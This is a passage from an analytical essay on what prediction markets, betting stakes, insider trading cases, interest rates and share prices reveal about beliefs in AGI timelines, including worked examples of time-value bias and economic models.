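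The methods that worked best in the experiments depend on feedback from resolved questions. A play-money market needs time for money to move from bad forecasters to good ones, and researchers need scores from earlier questions before they can give the best forecasters more weight. They could use records from politics or from short-term questions about AI, but nobody knows how well those skills carry over to AGI. Several people who lost bets on AI benchmarks found the benchmarks of little use for predicting when AGI would arrive.

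The teams' advantage at the start of long questions is the result most relevant to forecasting AGI, and it favors careful scoring and discussion over trading. But even these questions had to resolve within a tournament, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for the 2030s.

Delay also reduces the stake's present value. If a bettor can earn 4% a year elsewhere, $100 to be won or lost in seven years is worth only $76 today, even if AGI doesn't change the value of money.

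### The prices of distant contracts

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade. They found that prices were too close to 50 cents, especially when a contract had more than 100 days left. If the prices had been calibrated, events priced at 20 cents would have happened 20% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents would have happened 80% of the time. They actually happened 15.3% and 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%.

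Page and Clemen explain this by the cost of tying up money. Someone who buys a contract at 80 cents ties up 80 cents until the deadline, while someone who bets against it ties up only 20. A long wait therefore discourages buyers more than it discourages people betting against the contract, so the price falls toward 50 cents. For the same reason, a contract at 20 cents rises toward 50.

Only a patient trader could profit from the bias. Page and Clemen tested a strategy of buying every contract priced above 50 cents and betting against every contract priced below that, and the average return was 9.55%. The profit disappeared for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year.

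Newer markets have the same problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices were generally too close to 50 cents when the deadline was far away. The bias was largest and most persistent in political markets. By Le's estimate for political contracts with more than a month left, a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 8%, ignoring any general tilt toward yes or no. On Kalshi, the bias in political markets was worse for trades of more than 100 contracts than for trades of a single contract, although the evidence from Polymarket was less clear.

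We can't use Le's figures to correct the price of a contract on AGI by 2033, because they have no separate category for technology and they group together all contracts with more than a month to run. Long-dated entertainment contracts showed almost no bias, so the size of the correction depends on the subject.

A biased price can still be the best forecast available. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites research by Berg and colleagues in which election markets beat polls even over long horizons, but notes that this doesn't show the markets' very high and very low prices were calibrated. Low prices matter most for short AGI timelines, because people often quote a price of 5 or 10 cents as proof that traders take an early date seriously.

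### Seven years without interest

Suppose a platform pays no interest, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within seven years, and the traders think this has a 2% chance of happening. Over seven years, a dollar invested at 4% grows to 1.04⁷, or about $1.316. If traders care only about expected profit and plan to hold the contract until the deadline, Page and Clemen's model gives the prices at which someone with credence q will trade. They buy at price p only if

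q > 1.316p,

and bet against the event, which means putting up the other 1 − p, only if

1 − q > 1.316(1 − p).

Traders who put the chance of AGI arriving in time at 2% would buy only below 1.5 cents and bet against it only above 25.5 cents. Between those prices, they do better to leave their money where it is. At 20 cents, they would put up 80 cents to bet against AGI and expect to receive 98 cents seven years later, but the 80 cents would grow to $1.05 if left alone. Even someone certain that AGI won't arrive in time would do better not to bet against it below 24 cents.

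A few enthusiasts could therefore hold the price at 15 or 20 cents for years without anyone trading to correct it. An observer who read the price as a probability would think traders considered AGI up to ten times as likely as most of them did.

The wait also prevents trades between people who disagree. Adding the two conditions shows that the buyer's credence must be at least 31.6 percentage points higher than the seller's. A believer at 30% and a skeptic at 10% can't agree on any price, though they could easily agree on a bet that settled the next day. (The gap is somewhat smaller if the buyer expects AGI, and so the payout, well before the deadline.)

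Interest on the money in a position reduces the problem. If the platform paid 4% on each trader's stake, someone with a 2% credence would buy at any price below 2 cents and bet against the event at any price above that. If it paid 3% and let the interest compound, they wouldn't trade at prices between about 1.8 and 9.8 cents. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket began making similar payments on selected long-running contracts in 2025. Both can change their rates.

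Paying interest on traders' balances may not remove the bias completely. Intrade paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found distorted prices there. They suggest that skilled traders expect a series of short trades to earn more than bank interest, so they don't want to tie up their money in a contract that lasts a year or more.

Traders can also sell before the deadline. Suppose someone bets against AGI at 10 cents, putting up 90. If the price falls to 5 cents within a year, they can sell at a profit of 5 cents, or 5.6%, which is better than 4%. But this requires other traders to push the price down soon. If the price stays at 10 cents, a doubter who plans to hold until the deadline would do better to wait and bet about two years before it.

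Traders who plan to resell early can also push the price in the wrong direction. A trader who gives AGI a 2% chance may still buy at 10 cents, expecting an exciting announcement from an AI company to raise the price to 15. That trader is betting on how other people will react next year, so an observer would be wrong to infer a belief in AGI from the purchase.

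## How do pseudonymous forecasters treat stakes?

Many people who forecast AGI online use a lasting username or a cryptocurrency wallet instead of their legal name, so others can look up the account's record but can't easily find its owner. What the account can lose therefore affects both what a bet shows about the owner's beliefs and how carefully the owner thinks before making it.

### What an account can lose

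Forecasters on Metaculus can lose points and rank on the site's leaderboards and in tournaments such as the Metaculus Cup. A pseudonymous forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 90% chance and is wrong falls in the rankings, but their employer may not know the account is theirs.

Points can't reward every honest forecast. Metaculus shows a 1% chance, based on 168 forecasters, that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is q but reports r, and the site applies a Brier penalty only if people survive. The expected penalty is (1 − q)r², which is smallest when r is zero, whatever q is. Even someone who is 90% sure of extinction would get the best expected score by reporting 0%. The 1% figure may still reflect what the forecasters believe, but the scoring gave them no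 incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana, which costs about a cent per unit. For some users, the dollar value of a stake is a poor guide to how hard they think about it. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a user with about 121,000 mana, or roughly $1,200, described borrowing every day and investing only when the expected edge was above a set minimum, and complained that keeping up with rule changes felt like a job. Another used mana to measure forecasting skill and cared about percentage gains, not the amount. This user treated real money on Polymarket the same way, depositing a small sum and acting as if it were everything they had.

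Polymarket traders bet cryptocurrency from wallets. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) explains that a wallet doesn't show its owner's name, but that anyone can follow its transactions on a public ledger. A bad bet stays on the wallet's record permanently, but it becomes part of the owner's record only if someone connects the owner to the wallet.

Users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum mainly stake their reputations with other users, though some also bet money. Barnett and Besiroglu bet $500 against Tomás B. on their seven milestones without requiring more than a username.

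Long Bets, the site that hosts Kurzweil and Kapor's wager on the Turing test, removes the risk that the loser won't pay. Both sides pay in advance, the Long Now Foundation holds the money, and the winner's charity receives it. One EA Forum commenter called this arrangement largely symbolic and a little wasteful, because the money stays there until the bet ends.

### The same question on two sites

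To learn whether these stakes affect forecasts of AGI, we would need people on different sites to answer the same question. The closest match is between Metaculus's question about the first general AI system and Manifold's copy, which has the same criteria.

In spring 2026, Manifold showed an expected arrival year for AGI of 2036, based on only 23 traders. The Metaculus median at about that time, from some 1,800 forecasters, was September 2032, according to a March copy on Longterm Wiki. That median had been October 2033 in October 2025, and it moved to November 2030 later in 2026. Comparing Manifold's spring estimate with the latest Metaculus date therefore exaggerates the gap.

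Much of the remaining gap may arise because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median. Suppose we split the later Metaculus forecast into four periods, each with a quarter of the probability and with average dates of 2027, 2029, 2033 and 2050. The overall average is then almost 2035. The same beliefs could therefore appear as 2030 on Metaculus and 2035 on Manifold, so the two figures are not evidence that play-money traders are more skeptical.

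Between October 2025 and the later copy, the median for the easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, slipped from August to September 2027, while the median for the harder question moved almost three years earlier. The slip probably doesn't mean that forecasters expect slower progress in AI, since the easier question's date depends partly on when somebody tests a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

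The AGI questions on real-money sites are mostly about company announcements. In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. Someone could agree with both estimates, since OpenAI might announce AGI years before most traders would agree it had arrived. These prices therefore can't show whether people become more skeptical when they risk cash.

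### What happened to Manifold's loans

A contract on AGI can tie up play money for as long as it would real money. To free some of it, Manifold lent traders back part of their stake in mana, its play money, without interest. One user remembered Manifold promising that traders would get all their mana back in a couple of months. Someone who had bet 80 mana against AGI could soon use most of it for other bets.

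The creator of a market running to 2030 argued that the loans also made prices on long-term questions more trustworthy, because traders who expected the world to end before those questions resolved could borrow freely and never have to repay. The loans solved only part of these traders' problem, because they could use the mana only to make more bets, whereas Colbourn could give Grilo's €10,000 to a campaign.

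*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay on a forecasting blog, points out a more general weakness: the loan is always smaller than the cost of the bet and arrives later, so a trader still gives something up by waiting. Interest on the position, which Kalshi pays, would compensate for the wait itself.

In January 2026, Manifold tried both lending to traders and paying interest on their positions. It kept a free daily loan and added margin loans, which traders can take at any time at 0.03% a day. It also paid 5% a year on positions, but soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Under the rules as last edited, a trader can borrow up to 100% of their net worth in total and up to 5% of it on any one market. Users reported that margin loans were later restricted to subscribers, whose cheapest plan cost 500 mana a month.

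Interest makes margin loans useless for bets on distant AGI. Suppose a contract on AGI within seven years trades at 20%, and a doubter borrows the 80 mana needed to bet against it. After seven years they owe more than 140 mana, even without compounding, but receive only 100 mana if they win.

The loans are still free, but traders can now borrow less. Every mana that a trader borrows against an AGI contract counts toward the cap, so they can't borrow it for a market that closes next month. A user called Irigi wrote that a total cap without interest "just pushes people to invest in short term markets". The user with 121,000 mana had already borrowed more than the cap allowed and couldn't buy into a three-year market that offered a return of over 5%. Traders with plenty of unused credit won't notice the change. But the most active traders, who do the most to correct prices, now have less reason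 to correct a price that will take years to prove wrong.

### A skeptic and a stranger

A few exchanges on the EA Forum show how people reason about stakes when they don't know who they are betting against. These are individual opinions, and nobody has surveyed the forum to find out how common they are.

One commenter put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. When asked to bet, the commenter said they would gladly accept money on January 1, 2033 if AGI hadn't arrived, and pay if it had, but couldn't see why a believer would agree. They knew people sometimes structure these bets as loans, with the skeptic paying first, but refused to do this with a stranger in another country whom they couldn't force to repay, because it would amount to a gift.

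The arithmetic supports the commenter, though Caplan might suspect that someone so certain was making excuses. Suppose the commenter lends a believer $1,000 and gets back $2,000 after seven years unless AGI has arrived. The same $1,000 would grow to $1,316 at 4% a year. If the commenter gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by then, they should lend only if they think the believer is at least 66% likely to pay when due. If they give it a 10% chance, they would need 73%. The decision depends mostly on the believer's honesty and finances, so an observer can't learn much about the commenter's view of AGI from the refusal.

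The commenter's offer to accept payment in 2033 isn't much evidence of sincerity either, because they expected believers to turn it down and so risked little by making it.

A commenter in another thread, who put the chance of AGI within a decade below 0.05%, pointed out that the judge might rule incorrectly. This risk matters much more at extreme probabilities. If a skeptic gives AGI a 0.1% chance and the judge a 2% chance of ruling the wrong way, the believer's chance of winning is 0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02, or 2.1%. The skeptic should therefore demand the same odds as someone who trusts the judge completely and thinks AGI is 21 times as likely.

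Forum users have suggested ways to make strangers more trustworthy. One proposed using a third person who knows both bettors, or a blockchain escrow that either side could destroy. With the escrow, a bettor who cheated would risk losing everything in it, but so would one with an unreasonable opponent. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn thought that paying in donations made trust easier. That seems right, since bettors then have less to gain by cheating, though, as on Long Bets, they also have less to gain by winning.

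Manifold's users lend each other mana and use a risk score they devised themselves to decide who is likely to pay it back. In the market *What will be the highest RISK score for loan default?*, they bet on the best score held by any borrower who defaults, and any late payment counts as a default. Lenders can't go to court over a few thousand mana, but a borrower with a long history on the site has a reputation to protect, unlike someone who opened an account last week.

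### Betting for an audience

Another EA Forum commenter didn't think a willingness to bet could replace a record of well-calibrated predictions. The commenter wrote that betting in some communities close to effective altruism is "a status move and garners attention", which completely obscures whatever the bet might reveal. They might feel differently about a bet that the bettors kept secret until it was over. They would have real confidence in someone's timeline if reliable evidence showed that the person had made a substantial amount of money by betting repeatedly on AI in an anonymous market.

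The complaint about status applies to several of the public bets on AGI. Colbourn said he bet mainly to signal his concern. The commenter who objected to making up a bad bet's losses through publicity also cited a more extreme case from outside AI. In 2023, the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, then conceded. If he wanted to draw attention to a warning about the dollar, his stake reflects how much he valued the attention as well as what he believed about bitcoin.

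A pseudonym removes some of the reputational reward for betting. A trader whose wallet nobody can identify won't be invited onto podcasts for a brave bet on AGI, so money is a likelier motive. But someone who keeps the same username for years can earn status under it on LessWrong or Manifold, and may care about that status as much as other people care about the reputation of their real names.

The commenter didn't mention that people who keep bets secret until the bets are settled can disclose only the ones they won. To prevent this, both sides would have to register the bet and its terms with a third party in advance.

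Someone with many pseudonymous accounts can manufacture a perfect betting record. For example, they could open 32 accounts and bet on five questions at even odds, each time putting half of the still undefeated accounts on each side. One account is certain to win all five bets. The owner can balance the bets so that the total cost is little more than the fees, then show everyone the winner and abandon the rest. A long-standing account's record is therefore good evidence of skill only if its owner couldn't have had many others, or if it made so many bets that this method would have required implausibly many accounts, such as the more than one million needed to guarantee twenty straight wins.

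People who bet aren't typical of those with an opinion. One commenter on Grilo's post expected to make no bets even in a convenient marketplace, because on almost every issue people on either side of them would prefer to bet with each other. Another pointed out that if one side had more people, somebody would be left over to bet with the person in the middle. Still, a skeptic at 1% and a believer at 80% have more to gain from betting with each other than with someone at 30%, so public bets are likely to make opinion look more divided than it is.

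### Who makes money on Polymarket

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues measured how well anonymous traders do by examining 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, with $13.7 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram attributes the site's accuracy to an informed minority, about 3% of accounts, rather than to the crowd. According to crypto.news, the 67% of accounts that the researchers classed as unlucky or unskilled losers absorbed all of the losses.

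With so many traders, some will look skilled by luck. If each of 1.7 million accounts made ten even bets at random, about 1,700 would win all ten. The researchers therefore checked whether traders labeled skilled in one set of data were also labeled skilled in another. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*, a summary of the study, reports that 44% were. If the label reflected only luck, we would expect a figure closer to 3%, the share of all accounts labeled skilled. The repeated anonymous winnings that the commenter wanted to see would therefore be real evidence of skill, though more than half of the traders with a good record didn't keep it up.

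The study covers every subject on Polymarket, and most AI contracts there concern things like the next model release or next month's leaderboard, so its results aren't necessarily evidence about AGI. Raab (2025) put trading in AI markets across the prediction sites at around $20 million in August 2025. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's GPT-5 after noticing that other people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor the model. His trade required no opinion about when AGI would arrive. A thousand such trades would show that someone reads rules carefully, which would help in a bet on an AGI announcement but much less in forecasting AGI itself.

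### Employees with new wallets

Bettors who work at an AI company can also win repeatedly by using inside information. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The account holders may have been insiders, or they may just have followed the rumors closely.

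OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a February 2026 *WIRED* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. *WIRED* also reported 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets. One bettor used a new wallet to win $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board removed him in 2023, and made no further bets with it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that bettors staked $309,486 through 13 new wallets in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

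We would expect an insider to open a new wallet, make one large, correct bet and then stop trading, but a lucky gambler could do the same. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and stopped trading after it. Each dollar these accounts traded moved the price 7 to 12 times as much as a dollar from a skilled trader. The people behind them benefit from being able to abandon a pseudonym easily, even when they win.

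Abandoning a pseudonym may not protect the person behind it. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, alleging that the engineer used the Polymarket name AlphaRaccoon to bet on which people Google would list as its most searched of 2025. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the account risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million. These weren't bets on AI, and no court has ruled on the charges. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that, according to the charging documents, the engineer moved the winnings out and then removed the name from the account. Anyone could have copied the wallet's history before the name was removed.

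Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information because their trades made prices more accurate, according to Gizmodo. By August 2026, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*), so a pseudonym now protects its traders much less from prosecutors than from the public.

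Insiders could easily affect contracts on AGI announcements. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) found that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts on whether something would happen by a certain date, which is how most bets on AGI work. This doesn't prove that deadlines attract insiders, because such contracts are common anyway and the percentage could come from as few as eight cases. An OpenAI employee who had read a draft press release could buy the contract on an AGI announcement hours before the news was public, and the price would then be very accurate for those few hours.

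Employees know much less about 2033. They may have used an unreleased model and formed a better guess than the public's, but they can't look up the answer as the Google engineer allegedly did. Insider trading is therefore unlikely to make prices in markets on distant AGI dates much more accurate. It could make them less accurate, because outsiders who fear losing to insiders have a good reason not to trade.

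### Moving the price

People can also distort a market without any special knowledge. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with a "whale", a trader with far more money than the others and a mistaken view of the odds. The whale moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money. The other traders eventually pushed the price back, but took longer when they learned slowly or copied the market.

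If the model is right, contracts on distant AGI should be easy to distort. They often have few traders, so a whale needs less money to move the price. Traders betting on AGI by 2033 also rarely see evidence that could show the whale is wrong, unlike traders in election markets, who see new polls every week. A rich enthusiast could hold up the price of a small contract without intending to manipulate it, simply by buying what they thought was a bargain.

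Trading volume is an unreliable guide to how hard a price is to move. Fortune (2025) describes research at Columbia University on wash trading, in which someone trades between linked accounts to fake activity without risking anything. The researchers found signs of it on Polymarket but stressed that their figures were only estimates. If a contract has $5 million in volume, much less than that may come from people who disagree about the outcome.

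Bettors could also try to change the result. Under the terms listed on Polymarket Explorer, Polymarket's "best AI model" contracts pay according to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which depends on public votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could alter the rankings if the site had no defenses. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add defenses, and nobody has shown that bettors tried to manipulate the rankings.

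## Do interest rates and share prices reveal beliefs about AGI?

An AGI contract with a few dozen traders is easy to distort, but people also bet on the future in far larger markets, often without meaning to. Someone who pays into a pension for 2055 is betting that they will be alive then and that money will still be useful. A homeowner with a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage gains if interest rates later rise sharply. If Cowen is right that investments reveal more than small wagers do, bond and share prices should contain a lot of information about what people expect from AI.

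### Why believers should save less

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to extract that information from interest rates in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. The relationship is roughly

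r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The symbol ρ stands for impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it comes later. The yearly risk of death is δ, which Chow and colleagues count as part of ρ, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Finally, γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

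Suppose impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and nobody expects to die. With 2% growth, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. With 30% growth, it is 31%. Savers would then be so much richer next year that an extra dollar would benefit them only 1/1.3, or 77%, as much as it does today, and they won't lend unless interest makes up the difference. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 13%. We therefore can't tell from a high rate alone whether savers expect fast growth or fear extinction.

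### What bond prices implied in 2022

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between interest rates and growth in a longer version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They measured real interest rates using the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also compared real rates with professional growth forecasts for dozens of countries. When forecasters raised their long-run growth estimate by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average.

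That suggests a γ of about 0.5. At that value, the interest rate would still be 16% if people expected 30% growth. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates, and no country in the data had expected growth anywhere near 30%. The evidence on extinction is even more indirect. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

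Chow and colleagues modeled how AI timelines would affect real interest rates. In their model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of such AI and 5.9% with Ajeya Cotra's 2022 timeline. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13.

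These increases are close to the yearly probability of transformative AI, which is about 6.7% for a 50% chance over ten years and about 13% for a 50% chance over five. In the model, soon after transformative AI arrives, people are either dead or so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them, so a 30-year bond is worth buying mainly for the futures without transformative AI. For the same reason, raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

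The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022, up from below zero that March. In 2021 the UK sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low probability within ten years, and not a particularly high one even within 30 to 50. If people with short timelines were right, bonds were badly overpriced.

### Real rates in late 2026

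Real rates have risen since then. The US 10-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). In an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

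If AI caused the entire rise in the 30-year rate, about 1.2 percentage points, the model would imply that investors had raised their yearly probability of transformative AI by about 1.2 points. That adds up to roughly 11% over ten years. But Halperin thinks the main cause is probably central banks fighting inflation. He also suspects that technology companies are pushing rates up by borrowing to build data centers, which they might do even if they didn't expect AGI.

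The latest movements don't look like growing belief in AGI either. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates rather than expected inflation. In November, investors sold AI shares heavily and began to worry about slower growth. Expected inflation over the next ten years fell from 2.36% to 2.15%, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026). If nominal yields don't change, this fall raises the real rate by 0.21 points, so real rates can rise while investors are losing confidence in AI.

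Halperin still believes that bond prices are inconsistent with 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next 20. He considers such growth quite possible later, if AI automates nearly all human work. He concedes that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates. The method can therefore test the boldest forecasts, but it is little use for testing the 4 to 5% growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

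### Can informed traders move the rate?

Interest rates reflect beliefs about AI timelines only if people with enough money trade on those beliefs. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought most traders had not estimated the probability of transformative AI, and that the few who had controlled too little money to affect rates. Another pointed out that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street would use the firm's money for a bet on interest rates that might take years to pay off.

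Defenders replied that traders have a huge incentive to look for probabilities they have overlooked. Chow and colleagues estimated how much money was at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, which lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A three-point rise would cut their value by 12%, or $2 trillion, with about half of the loss coming from bonds with more than ten years to run.

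In a 2025 interview, Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin added that the opinion of the trader on the edge of buying or selling sets the price, not the average trader's opinion, and that this trader may be unusually well informed. His example of an informed investor was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund trades on the expectation of rapid AI progress and who expects interest rates to rise when bond traders come to expect the same. But the fund had about $1.5 billion, less than a ten-thousandth of $17 trillion.

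Several commenters compared AI to Covid. Some of them were stocking up on supplies in early February 2020, while share prices didn't crash until February 20. Others answered that few forecasters had expected a disaster in January, so the market was late by weeks at most. Even if that is right, traders could follow Covid through daily case counts, and they have no measure as clear for judging whether AGI will arrive in 2040.

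The claim that traders have never thought about AGI is less plausible now than it was in January 2023. By 2025, according to Halperin, banks were writing about AI's effect on long-run growth, but their average ten-year growth forecasts had hardly changed. The banks seem more likely to have doubted that AI would greatly raise growth than to have overlooked the possibility.

A trader who expects AGI may still not want to bet on it. One way to bet is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. This trade profits only when other investors change their minds. If that happens a year before AGI, the trader has a year to enjoy the money. One commenter imagined ending up with eight-figure wealth and three years of normal life left.

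Chow and colleagues answered that the market would fail to correct itself in time only if AI took off very suddenly and traders were very slow to notice. They added that believers can profit by borrowing even if the market never corrects. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and otherwise expects the same income as now, should borrow at any real rate below 100%. This is the same argument as the loan objection to prepaid bets, and it is limited in the same way, because few believers have enough collateral to borrow the amounts that would raise the rate for everyone.

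### If growth passes savers by

The formula also assumes that the people who save are the people who get richer. If AGI enriches a few investors in Silicon Valley and everyone else fears losing their job, most people will want to save more. Chow and colleagues replied that wealthy people have more influence on interest rates, so their wish to spend would dominate. They also didn't think the economy could grow 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

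Risk weakens the first reply. Suppose a saver thinks AI is equally likely to raise their income by 30% next year or cut it by 20%. They expect 5% growth on average, and if they were certain of it, the formula would give a real rate of 6%. But an extra dollar would be so much more useful after a cut that, with γ at 1, they would lend at a real rate of almost zero.

The economist Caleb Maresca has built a full model of an economy with this kind of division. According to the paper's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, and the gap between the expected return on shares and the safe rate widens from 6% to over 20%. In such an economy, shareholders get most of the gains, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds may become poorer and save out of caution.

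Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, and that it matters, for example, whether growth brings more of the same goods or entirely new ones. A medieval horseman with plenty of horses had little use for more money, but a person who expects a treatment for aging in 2040 has a strong reason to save for it. Halperin considers this one of the two or three best arguments against his theory. He answers that new goods haven't broken the link between growth and interest rates in the past, and that people in such a rich economy could probably afford the treatment without having saved.

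### A race to be rich before AGI

An earlier model by Maresca gives the opposite result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save heavily before AGI, but interest rates still rise.

Households in this model can save by buying capital, such as machines and buildings, or by lending to each other through bonds. When transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment, not counting bonds. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI workers.

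Capital therefore earns its ordinary return and also improves the household's relative position after AGI. Households will lend only if the interest makes up for losing both, so the interest rate equals the ordinary return on capital plus a premium for the lost position. As households save more, capital becomes plentiful and its ordinary return falls, but the premium keeps interest rates high. Because all households save the same amount, they give up consumption without getting ahead of one another.

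The one-year interest rate starts at 9.9% with timelines based on Cotra's forecasts and at 16.3% with timelines from Metaculus, compared with about 3% in both cases without the race. The thirty-year rate starts at a little over 12% in both cases, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% respectively without the race.

In the model, households also save about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Every household begins with the same wealth and beliefs, and the number of AI workers is fixed, though in reality companies could build more. Still, the two models show that what interest rates reveal about beliefs depends heavily on who saves and what they stand to lose. A 30-year rate below 3% is even stronger evidence that savers don't expect AGI soon if the race is realistic, but hardly any evidence if the later model is right.

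### What a share in an AI company pays for

Buying shares in a chip maker is an indirect bet on AGI, because shareholders get paid for the company's profits, not for AGI arriving by a certain date. Suppose one investor sees a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2033 and the share will be worth five times as much, a 60% chance that AI will be merely useful and the share will double, and a 20% chance that the share will lose 70% of its value. On average, they expect it to be worth 2.26 times today's price. Another investor puts the same three chances at 2%, 88% and 10%, and expects 1.89 times today's price. Both would probably buy, though the first thinks AGI is ten times as likely as the second does.

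A shareholder can also be right about AGI and lose money. Chow and colleagues point out that a private company may build it, as OpenAI was when they wrote, or that a government may take over the company that does. AI companies may also have promised to give away their largest profits. In February 2026 Citrini published an essay describing a scenario in which AI replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed, and share prices fell soon after it went viral. If the essay caused the fall, investors were selling because they feared the economic effects of very capable AI.

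Even a boom that benefits every company can lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. In a simple model where dividends grow at rate g forever, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 2. With 2% growth, r is 5% and the share is worth 33 times its next dividend. With 5% growth, r is 11% and the share is worth only 17 times its next dividend. If γ is 1, faster growth doesn't change the multiple. Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1.

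An investor can't express a belief in extinction by choosing between shares, bonds and cash. All three are worthless to their owner if everyone is dead, so the choice should depend only on what happens if people survive. Someone who sees a 40% chance of extinction, and a boom otherwise, should hold the same shares as an optimist who is sure of the boom. But the pessimist's belief should affect how much they save, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates.

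### How prices respond to new models

Studying how interest rates change around AI news avoids having to explain their overall level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around the releases of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They had found a similar fall in the first version, which covered only 2023 and 2024.

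They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier, and hardly changed around the 13 when they moved it later. In the main test, a fall as large as the overall one would occur by chance about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days on each side. The evidence is therefore only suggestive.

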